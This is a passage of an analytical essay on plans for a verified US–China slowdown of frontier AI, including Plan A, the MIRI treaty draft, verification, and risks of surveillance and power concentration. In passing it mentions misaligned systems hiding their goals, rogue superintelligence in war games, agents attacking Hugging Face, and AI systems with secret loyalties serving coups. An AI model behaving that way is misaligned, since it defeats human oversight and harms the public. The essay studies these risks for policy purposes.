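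Friedman doubts that such terms exist. Beijing would be attracted by access to American research and time to catch up, the terms Washington would most dislike. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection cannot solve this, because the dispute is over what each side gets when everyone complies. In the last row of the table, no division of the benefits would work, because each government would want more than 72 of the 120 points.

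Kokotajlo's best answer is that "the United States wins" is a misleading description. The winner might be one company or one president, with enough power to end American democracy, and other nuclear powers might attack before the race was over. If this led officials to value an American victory at 70 instead of 100, the race in the second row would be worth about 52 to them and they would prefer the deal. This argument should persuade most officials and voters, but it is weakest for the few people who expect to hold the power themselves, some of whom would have to approve the deal.

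The deal might also be worth less than 60 because signing carries risks. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the critique that calls Plan A half a deal, points out that mutually assured compute destruction would let each rival cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, Beijing might gain by triggering it. Chinese officials might also fear an unstable American president.

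### Does China think it is losing?

The same critic doubts that China would see itself as the loser. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. But China is ahead in electricity generation, batteries, industrial and humanoid robots, drones and many other technologies. The critic finds it hard to believe that a rising, confident power would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid its downfall.

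One of the scenario's writers conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does. In the game, this holds only if both governments notice the change. Both prefer the deal when they see their chances as even, but neither does if China becomes confident while the United States remains confident.

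Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently believe time is on their side and won't want a deal while they believe it. He expects them to realise eventually that the American compute advantage will last and that they don't have decades to overcome it. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about what a secretive leadership will conclude. The critic notes that *AI 2027* also relied on Chinese views converging with its authors' own.

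### Two historical analogies

When asked to compare the situation with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Kokotajlo said that in both cases a leading power restrains itself to get a deal. He conceded two large differences. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks AI systems built under present conditions more likely than not would. A president also cannot use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be useful in any domestic power struggle.

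Both differences strengthen the case for an AI deal if leaders accept them, but they also make the danger harder to see. The critic notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a government would learn of a dangerous AI advance from experts, who are known for disagreeing.

The NPT is also a weaker example of self-restraint than the analogy suggests. It let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and mainly restricted everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries, particularly West Germany, from getting the bomb. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for a US–Chinese deal to stop third countries from building superintelligence, but a poor one for a country giving up its lead over its main rival.

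An earlier American proposal is closer to that case. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its weapons until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In the game's terms, they took a quarter of a century to move from the second row of the table to the third.

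Beijing may draw a different lesson from this history. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the USSR's decline. It adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. A president who presented an AI deal as a new NPT might therefore be making the wrong argument.

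Kokotajlo also uses his preferred comparison, the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, to argue that a shock can quickly make an impossible policy possible. The Soviet Union had nearly been an ally of Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland, so an alliance with it was unthinkable until Hitler invaded it in 1941.

The comparison also shows that the timing of the shock matters a great deal. The Soviet Union survived the invasion long enough to receive help. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which participants play governments and companies during an AI crisis. The United States and China quite often agree to shut AI down, though not in most games, and usually only after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue, when it is too late.

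### Can a president deliver the United States?

The game treats each country as one player, but Friedman objects that the United States is not a single actor. Private companies own the AI laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and spending, courts decide property and constitutional claims, federal agencies have overlapping powers, and states influence energy and construction. In Plan A, a president quickly gets all of them to cooperate with a regime that is supposed to last a decade.

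Formal treaties also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block one. The United States signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political commitment instead, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Even with Senate approval, a later president could withdraw, as the American withdrawal from the INF missile treaty showed.

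Friedman also argues that state capacity varies by task. China is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions but is much slower to command industry. Plan A in effect assumes that each country has the strengths of both. Publishing research would let outside experts supply some of the knowledge that regulators lack, but it would not give an agency legal authority or the means to enforce its decisions. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of a different treaty plan, similarly concludes that the campaign group ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would probably struggle in China because it is based on a misunderstanding of how one-party systems work.

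The main reply is that governments can change faster than their critics expect. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of a Claude model with an export control order. The reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter cites past nationalisations and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. On this view, a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, so a deal with China may be incompatible with private ownership of the laboratories.

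These examples show that Washington can act suddenly, but sustaining a policy for a decade is harder. The Claude order was brief and ended in a bargain with Anthropic. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Prohibition, the commenter's example of drastic American policy, needed a constitutional amendment and lasted less than 14 years.

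Plan A does not claim to have solved this problem. *Additional research for Plan A* lists American domestic governance among the especially uncertain parts of the scenario, because it is political and further from the authors' expertise.

### Controlling the chips

China's government can give orders to its companies more easily than Washington can, but it may not be able to prove that they have obeyed. Smuggled chips pass through middlemen whose records may be false. Kokotajlo worries that both sides could want a deal and still fail to make one, because Beijing could not account for its chips and Washington would assume it was hiding them. For a deal, it matters more that China knows where the chips are than that the United States does. Because weakly enforced export controls encourage smuggling, he would either enforce the American controls properly or repeal them.

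New chips are easier to count because few firms make them. Alexander describes the countries outside the United States and China that host those firms as client states on very short leashes. Friedman thinks this ignores their bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced chip-making machines, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan has TSMC. Each government could demand something in return for admitting Chinese and American auditors. Taiwan might well ask for a security guarantee, which Beijing would never accept.

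The industry will not stay concentrated forever either. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer governments delay, and export controls give China a strong reason to build its own complete supply chain.

### The closing technical window

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that their agreement would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today". The main obstacle was political, but several developments could make the agreement inadequate by the time leaders are ready to sign it.

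Better algorithms are the most predictable reason the MIRI draft's compute limits would become outdated. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, as they have historically, then by November 2029, four years after the draft, a training run at its limit could match one that took 81 (3⁴) times as much compute in 2025. To stay as strict, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifth of one, roughly a good home computer. AI 2040 dates its deal to 2029, so if a government picked up the MIRI draft that year, the draft's numbers would be badly out of date.

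Existing models could also become too dangerous to run, and the draft does little to restrict their use. OpenAI showed with its first reasoning models in 2024 that a model can perform better if it uses more compute for each answer, so a lab could raise capability without a new training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trained, so a limit on further training would not have stopped them.

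Secret facilities are the least predictable threat. The MIRI team thinks that large, hidden, state-run AI sites probably don't exist today, but that governments may build them as they recognise what superintelligence could mean for their power. The plans need leaders to recognise this too, but a government that became convinced of the danger could negotiate, hide a data centre, or do both.

The political conditions for a deal therefore tend to improve as the technical ones worsen. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, says that a deal becomes more politically viable as AI has larger effects on the world, but that by then it may be too late. The co-author thinks Plan A probably won't happen on any timeline, but wants to make the case for it to both the Trump administration and its successor.

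There is even less time for the engineering. If a deal must begin a year before automated coding, Kokotajlo's median forecast puts the deadline at the end of 2027. Engineers would therefore have to be building the inspection devices in earnest by the end of 2026. Friedman notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of that work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track.

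## How do the authors think the world could get there?

The proposed routes differ mainly in what comes first. AI 2040 starts with a run of alarming incidents, after which a president offers China a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks American domestic regulation should come first. The MIRI team has sketched a route in which Washington and Beijing gradually expand talks and disclosures, while the book's draft treaty would have governments go straight to a halt.

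### A crisis, then an offer

The scenario begins with politics much like today's. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, a weak transparency law passes in 2027, and candidates fight the 2028 election over rival plans for AI. New AI systems then repeatedly alarm officials, in episodes that Astral Codex Ten calls "Mythos moments" after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. These convince the government that it is losing control, and the new president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts. Other countries join later as observers with almost no voting power, and follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

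The AI Futures Project put much of its effort into making it believable that China would accept an American offer. Its story does not explain why the United States would make that offer, and simply assumes a wise president.

Alexander thinks a plan has to be ready in advance. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan at the time shapes it. He also describes Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician suggests banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, voters could ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

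In *plan a by ai 2040*, an outside reviewer thinks warnings are arriving at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into a deal like this, but has little confidence in that forecast. The reviewer says politicians do not yet take the danger very seriously, and opinions are shifting so fast that current views are a poor guide to next year's. As the reviewer reads the story, better political decisions come only just in time.

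A government will probably act in a crisis, but it could easily choose something other than Plan A. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that if AI becomes the main issue, candidates will try to outdo one another and the simplest proposal will win. That would count against a verified deal with China, which is one of the most complicated proposals available.

American politics in 2026 gives some support to this objection, because the proposal that has attracted attention is a pause on building data centres. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that only two potential 2028 candidates, both progressive Democrats, have expressed any support for one. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned in the same article that Vice President JD Vance could take up the idea first and make the Democrats look slow. Vance has read *AI 2027*,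 so he already knows something about the subject. But a candidate could win an election on AI without bringing the deal any closer. A data-centre pause would leave companies free to train stronger models on the chips they already have, would not involve China, and would stop the construction that Plan A wants to continue under inspection.

Even a willing president might struggle to negotiate the terms. The reviewer thinks the cap on robots would be the hardest part, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. A limit per person would erode China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already has. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. In the United States, Democrats might want strict caps to protect jobs, while Republicans might want high caps to create wealth.

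The reviewer would leave robots out of the main deal and negotiate over them a year or two later. This makes sense for the first negotiation because too few robots exist at the start to matter much if the deal fails. However, the reviewer's median date for a large shock to employment is 2031, and they expect Americans to demand a cap on robots before then, while the Chinese government faces less pressure for one. The postponed negotiation could therefore come at a bad time.

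### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo has since changed the order. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This removes the need for a foreign government's consent at the start, and most of the first steps would be useful even if China never agreed:

- a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use for research, for example 20 per cent, with the other 80 per cent serving customers
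- tracking of AI chips, which both plans need before inspectors can check anything
- legal protection for whistleblowers, who might reveal a covert project that satellites miss
- more AI expertise inside the government
- export controls that the government either enforces properly or repeals

He also wants companies to set up divisions that build verification devices, tools for auditing data centres without exposing private data, and kits that convert existing data centres to run only inference.

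The 20 per cent limit is the only item on the list that would directly slow AI research. Kokotajlo says it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". The limit would push them that way by reserving most chips for customers.

Its effect can be estimated from the AI Futures Project's own figures. In a race, about half of the world's chips would be used for AI research, so a limit of 20 per cent would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5. If ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, then cutting compute by a factor of 2.5 makes it about 1.9 times slower, and an explosion that would have taken a year would take nearly two. But the limit applies to a share of a growing total. If total compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 2.5 in about seven months, so companies under the limit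 would always have as much research compute as they would otherwise have had seven months earlier. This delay is useful but far shorter than the decade that Plan A aims for. To hold research compute steady, the share would have to keep falling.

The rule would also need a careful definition of research. An AI system uses chips in much the same way whether it is designing experiments for its developer or answering a customer, so regulators would have to look at who is making the request and why. American officials could legally require companies to hand over records that show this. Persuading a company to show the same records to Chinese inspectors would be much harder.

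It is harder to explain why China would accept the invitation. In the simple game used earlier to compare the two governments' choices, a country gets 70 if it races while the other holds back, and 60 if it joins a deal. So if the United States had already committed itself to restraint, China would do better by racing. China would have reason to accept only if the United States could credibly threaten to speed up again, or if China would probably fail to win on its own.

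Kokotajlo relies partly on the second possibility, because he thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. Suppose that China races against an American industry that has slowed down, that the chance of catastrophe is still 30 per cent, and that otherwise China wins with probability w. If China does not win, the United States does, and the outcome is worth 20 to China. China then prefers the deal if:

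0.7 × (100w + 20(1 − w)) < 60, which gives w < 0.82

Chinese leaders would therefore have to believe that they had at least an 82 per cent chance of winning before racing became the better choice. That condition would be hard to meet if Kokotajlo is right about how much China borrows, and easier if China could take the lead alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up within about six months of a full American pause. A limit on research compute is milder than a pause, so the American lead would shrink more slowly, but the president would still have limited time to get an answer from Beijing.

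### MIRI's six stages

The MIRI team describes a more conventional diplomatic route in an appendix to its agreement. The team calls this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It is based on how countries have built up transparency in other fields. The table compares each stage with the situation in October 2026.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Position in October 2026 |
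|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Declare jointly that they will not use AI for certain purposes or be first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips and developing verification | The leaders have agreed to continue talks; no cyberattack pledge announced |
| 2. Communication | Set up secure channels between officials; exchange confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems; give notice of large training runs | An incident channel agreed; no reports or advance notice agreed |
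| 3. Commitments | Negotiate training limits and chip controls, and test the methods for checking them | Not started |
| 4. Agreement | Put the full agreement into force | Not started |
| 5. Preparation | Work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power | Not started as a joint effort |
| 6. Superintelligence | Build it with the solutions found in stage 5 | Not started |

The early stages are much less demanding than Plan A. The yearly reports would describe each system's purpose, its capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily make similar reports. The cyberattack pledge would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

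A second appendix lists measures governments could start now. Several overlap with Kokotajlo's list, including chip tracking and recruiting experts. Others are diplomatic, such as hotlines between the two governments and joint standards for testing whether openly released models could help someone make biological weapons. The MIRI team also asks governments to avoid steps that would make a later agreement harder, such as building covert data centres.

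In Stage 4, inspectors would go to every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the day the agreement took effect, because the largest clusters could pass the legal training limit soonest. They would cover clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. A government could not send inspectors on the first day unless it had spent the previous months or years finding the buildings, training staff and installing cameras. The team also suggests paying owners to hand over small clusters, or offering them cheap electricity in a monitored site. The summary tables put the registration of the smallest covered clusters in the second year, which fits poorly with the 120 days in the text of the agreement.

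The appendix gives no dates. If a deal has to start by the end of 2027, as Kokotajlo's forecast implies, the two governments have about 15 months to get through the first three stages, or five months per stage. A deadline at the end of 2028 would give them nine months per stage. The superpowers took nine years to go from opening their hotline in 1963 to first limiting their long-range missiles in 1972, so the Cold War offers little reason to expect such fast progress without a severe shock.

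### Should governments start with small steps?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not want governments to spend that time on preliminary steps. In a note to the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that worried states might prefer measures that let AI research continue but keep open the option of stopping it later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already clearly out of hand, and they are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late.

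The second reason conflicts directly with the AI 2040 route, which relies on incidents to make the danger obvious in time. There is reason to doubt that they will. Kokotajlo himself warns that misaligned systems may hide their goals, and in his team's war games, an agreement to shut AI down usually comes too late. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave a fairly clear warning while developers could still contain them. Similar incidents could persuade governments even if the most dangerous systems never revealed themselves.

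Another risk is that small steps replace large ones. War on the Rocks (2026), an online publication on defence and foreign policy, notes that negotiating modest measures can become an end in itself. A president who has set up a dialogue can claim to have dealt with the problem, and a company that has accepted voluntary testing can use it to argue against a law.

But the two MIRI texts conflict less than they seem to. Scher and colleagues do not recommend their stages, and the book's note directs readers to the technical team's work on smaller steps in case it helps. More importantly, a government that followed the book's advice tomorrow would still need to locate the chips and check what they were being used for, and the devices for doing so are not ready.

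The objection is therefore strongest against steps that only show good intentions, such as a declaration of principles, and weak against locating chips or testing verification equipment. People who want a halt next year and people who want to keep the option open should both want the work on chips and verification to begin now. They would disagree about whether to let training continue in the meantime.

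### The call to pace the frontier

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was published in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

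This is the clearest sign so far that the people who would have to slow down might agree to do so. In the AI 2040 route, it could give a president political cover. In Kokotajlo's route, embedded evaluators could supply some of the knowledge that government regulators lack.

However, the commitment falls well short of either route. Admitting evaluators does not limit what a company may train, and a voluntary promise gives no government, domestic or foreign, a right of entry. Amodei's second step would be an actual slowdown, but no company can take it alone. Plan A and the MIRI agreement cover his third step, which companies cannot carry out at all.

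### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have moved closer, but on a different question. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the American side proposed a dialogue that would also let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

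The summit adopted the idea. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next meeting is due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that outperforms the best humans. He adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. We therefore cannot say whether an event like the attack on Hugging Face would count.

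The Chinese account, as War on the Rocks quotes it, says that the two countries can continue their dialogue on AI, discuss its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. It also says that "AI must be kept under human control". That sentence is the closest either government has come to expressing the concern behind the slowdown plans. It extends the language of the 2024 nuclear understanding to AI as a whole, but it sets no limits and mentions no means of verification.

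War on the Rocks considers the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, not arms control. These are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental escalation. The September agreement would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and it includes no verification or enforcement.

Such measures can still be valuable. The United States used the 1963 hotline to talk to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used a successor in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. In the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, a false AI-generated report reportedly almost started a war between the United States and China. A working channel would help with such mistakes, whatever happens to frontier training.

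The Cold War record gives less reason to hope that measures like the hotline will lead to limits. The hotline led to risk reduction centres in 1987, whose work expanded to cyber incidents in 2013, but these were still ways of communicating, and separate treaties limited the weapons. Voluntary measures are also easy to drop. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

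Both governments say they intend to go faster, and neither leader had to give that up to agree to talk. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News reported in September that he had ruled out "putting on brakes". Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) describes the Republican approach as laissez-faire with occasional interventions, aimed at beating China. The Democrats have not agreed on an alternative, and their scattered proposals come mostly from the party's left. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI as a central part.

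War on the Rocks argues that arms control is unlikely soon because the great powers have little interest in new treaties, AI has so many civilian uses that cheating would be hard to detect, and both countries are unsure how much military advantage AI will bring. The verification tools in Plan A and the MIRI agreement could help with detection, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about military advantage, which gives each government a reason to avoid committing to limits.

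At the summit, as in AI 2040, a president made China an offer and China accepted, but this offer was to exchange information about incidents. Washington has not taken Kokotajlo's first step, which is to limit its own companies' research compute. The two countries agreed to one item from the second stage of MIRI's plan before they had completed the first.

The November meeting could go further without either side accepting a limit. Advance notice of large training runs would be a good test, because it is part of the second MIRI stage and would require each government to know what its companies were doing. An agreed list of reportable incidents would be more modest, but it would settle what the channel is for. A second statement about human control would add little. Asia-Pacific leaders are also due to gather in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, which gives Trump and Xi an occasion to announce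 something.

### The authors' odds

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but, in the 80,000 Hours interview, puts the chance that it or something like it happens at only 5 to 20 per cent. The project still calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". The range is provisional, since Kokotajlo has already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, as Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* notes. "Something like it" is also loosely defined. A treaty with capability limits but no published research might count, while a hotline presumably would not.

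Each step could be plausible even with an overall estimate this low. Suppose four things must happen in order: a president becomes convinced, makes the offer, gets China's agreement, and has verification ready in time. If each were equally likely once the earlier ones had happened, an overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply a 47 per cent chance for each step, and an estimate of 20 per cent would imply 67 per cent. Raising the chance of one step from 50 to 90 per cent would nearly double the overall chance. Of the four, verification is the step engineers can most easily improve without waiting for an election.

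A deal would also have to last. One co-author puts the chance that a slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. If that is right, the chance that the world both reaches a deal and keeps it in good order for a decade is between 2.5 and 10 per cent.

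## Would the regime concentrate power?

A slowdown deal could achieve its purpose and still leave too much power in too few hands. Its inspectors would monitor the computers that may soon run much of the economy, and two governments would write most of the rules. Critics also fear that China would gain if the deal collapsed, and that officials, companies or AI systems could capture the regime from within. Plan A argues that racing would concentrate power far more, and that its proposal would spread power.

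### Surveillance and state control of computing

When AI 2040 came out, several people said its chip rules would create an Orwellian dystopia. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that the rules are ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, prove their premises are secure, and record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Doctors and patients find the system infuriating, but a month's supply still costs $14 and most people never notice the rules.

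Alexander expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent rise would cancel out about seven weeks of that decline. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly made chipmakers verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a plan to sell some chips to China, and hardly anyone called the requirement dystopian.

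The critic who called Plan A half a deal has a different complaint, which the medicine comparison does not answer. Unlike a pharmacy's record of who bought pills, AI traffic reveals what people are working on and worrying about. According to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Plan A would give governments physical access to this traffic in readable form, through taps on optical cables. In the scenario, businesses, engineers and politicians do most of their work with AI, so the taps would reach almost everything. The critic asks whether readers would accept a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

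Better engineering solves part of this problem. The verification design described earlier protects an American customer from the Chinese government, but not from the US government, which could order the company to hand over the records. A defender of Plan A pointed out that the US government can already do this in theory. Another commenter replied that officials currently have to go through a company and have good reason to suspect wrongdoing, and that direct access to the hardware would remove this check.

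Plan A's main protection is zero data retention. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* offers this for most everyday uses, but only with models behind the frontier. Companies would have to keep logs when AI helps build robots or chips, or does research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, and some ordinary customers' conversations, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

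The worldwide cap on fully private service is about one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people. That might be enough for casual chat with a small model, but not for an economy that runs on AI. If companies filled all the caps, 99.9 per cent of the compute would have no privacy guarantee. The cap is so strict because inspectors check what a data centre has been doing by testing its stored records, and they cannot test records that the company has deleted. Inspectors could reduce this conflict between privacy and inspection by checking a sample immediately in a sealed computer and then wiping it, but the deal would have to require this.

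The critic's strongest point is that nothing in the plan would enforce the privacy rules. A government that breaks the limits on training could lose its data centres, but it would face no penalty for secretly reading its citizens' conversations. The ban on new open-weight models makes this worse, because those models let a mid-sized company run AI on its own servers. The critic compares them to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt when plenty of ordinary people use it.

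Plan A's defenders reply that the alternatives are no better. Companies already watch their customers' chats. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier, after about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. One of the scenario's authors argues that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI, and that only Plan S could plausibly be less frightening. Under Plan A, a customer who distrusted one government could choose a provider in another country. The critic takes little comfort from a choice between American, Chinese and European regulators.

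This reply is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it does not justify leaving the privacy rules unenforced. Since the same author would accept much more private service, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

The MIRI agreement allows much less new AI, so governments would have less to read, but its research bans would require officials to interview researchers and gather intelligence on them. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more. They fear that stronger AI would make mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression much easier, and a halt would stop those tools from improving. Governments would still have today's models, which can already read far more messages than any secret police could.

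### Rule by two powers

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Their governments would start with no vote under the MIRI agreement. Under Plan A, they would be observers with almost no voting power, compensated with a share of the benefits. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that including them in Plan A isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but that it would be a nice gesture.

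One of the scenario's authors argues that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. The critic doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any influence, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted. Both claims could be true, since a regime can be better than a dictatorship and still illegitimate.

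Signatures alone would not make the regime legitimate. The MIRI team expects sanctions to bring in reluctant states, and a government that signs to avoid sanctions has not really agreed. Whether the rules bind the countries that wrote them matters more. Both plans do better on this than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the AI limits would also apply to the United States and China.

Both plans do worse on giving other countries a say and on making their benefits secure. A country that receives data centres as a goodwill gesture can lose them over an unrelated dispute, particularly if Washington or Beijing can switch off its chips. Governments could improve this without giving up their vetoes by writing each country's share into the treaty and allowing a shutdown only after a proven breach. They could also give observers the right to demand an inspection or a published answer to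 an objection.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a bargain of this type. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A small state could then earn access by meeting a known standard instead of relying on a superpower's favour. But the proposal would also let a partnership led by the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs, which would replace rule by two powers with rule by one bloc.

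Middle powers could also try to become AI powers themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the University of Oxford published in November 2025, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent, leaving about 5 per cent for everyone else. On these figures, a mid-sized country probably cannot build frontier models alone. It can depend on American or Chinese systems, or do without them and fall behind. The paper therefore proposes the kind of pooled project described earlier, run by what it calls "bridge powers".

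Plan A could make this easier, because its published research would spare the bridge powers much of the cost of catching up. By Forethought's figures, countries other than the two superpowers would own 45 per cent of the world's compute by 2040, compared with about 10 per cent now. Since Plan A settles disputes largely by bargaining strength, that compute should give them some influence even without a vote. But it would be spread over more than 190 countries, so they would have to act together, and Washington and Beijing would have a strong incentive to negotiate with them one at a time.

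### A stronger China if the deal fails

Many American officials would worry more about China than about the rights of observers. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, names China as one of its two big worries, along with the build-up of chips. China now trails the United States in compute and algorithms. Under Plan A, it would nearly catch up in compute and, thanks to publication, catch up completely in algorithms.

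If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today. If both sides did destroy them, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. It also has a larger industrial base to rebuild with. Forethought thinks it very plausible that China would end up dominant, and that this would likely lead to a single global dictator.

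Forethought nevertheless calls the objection "far from decisive", because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese domination. As a rough calculation, suppose the deal has an even chance of breaking down, and a breakdown makes a Chinese victory 30 percentage points more likely than it would be in a race today. Signing the deal then adds 15 points to the chance of a Chinese victory. Someone who thinks that outcome half as bad as an AI takeover should still sign if the deal cuts the risk of takeover by more than 7.5 points, or by more than 15 points if they think the two equally bad. The 30 points are only illustrative, and the figure would be smaller for a better-enforced deal.

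The MIRI agreement would openly give up the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback. But China might be in a weaker position if this agreement broke down than if Plan A did. The MIRI agreement bans the most important research, so China would have fewer new algorithms to copy, and it doesn't call for China to build a huge number of data centres. The American lead in models would lose much of its value during the halt, but most of the lead in chips might survive. China could still close the chip gap over several decades.

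Forethought would like a version of Plan A that does more to preserve the current balance of power. China would have less reason to sign that version, since the chance to catch up is a large part of what Plan A offers it. The worry also depends on an American victory being much safer, which Kokotajlo disputes because a president or company that won the race could end democracy at home.

### Capture from within

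The people who run the regime could also abuse it. A regulator who licenses data centres can punish companies that criticise the government, and a company that dominates the industry can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which AI makes this more dangerous than ordinary corruption:

- AI systems that obey only the head of an institution, so that a leader no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants
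- secret loyalties, which make a system serve someone other than its apparent owner
- exclusive access, where a small group has far stronger AI than anyone else

A commenter on the half-a-deal critique argued that this danger exists in nearly every plan. In the commenter's view, for any plan that spreads power, the governments and companies in charge would always prefer an otherwise identical version in which they keep the power for themselves. The commenter could see why China might agree to Plan A, but not why it would choose Plan A over the same plan without the privacy rules. Only a complete shutdown seemed safe to the commenter, because it would leave nobody holding the technology.

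Alexander similarly fears that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, which would concentrate power, but never require companies to publish their algorithms, which would spread it. Plan A is designed so that the two rules work together, but the ban is much easier to pass. Leading companies would fight the publication rule, while some of them would gain from a ban that removed free competitors. A legislature could guard against this by putting both rules in one law, with the ban taking effect only after publication had begun.

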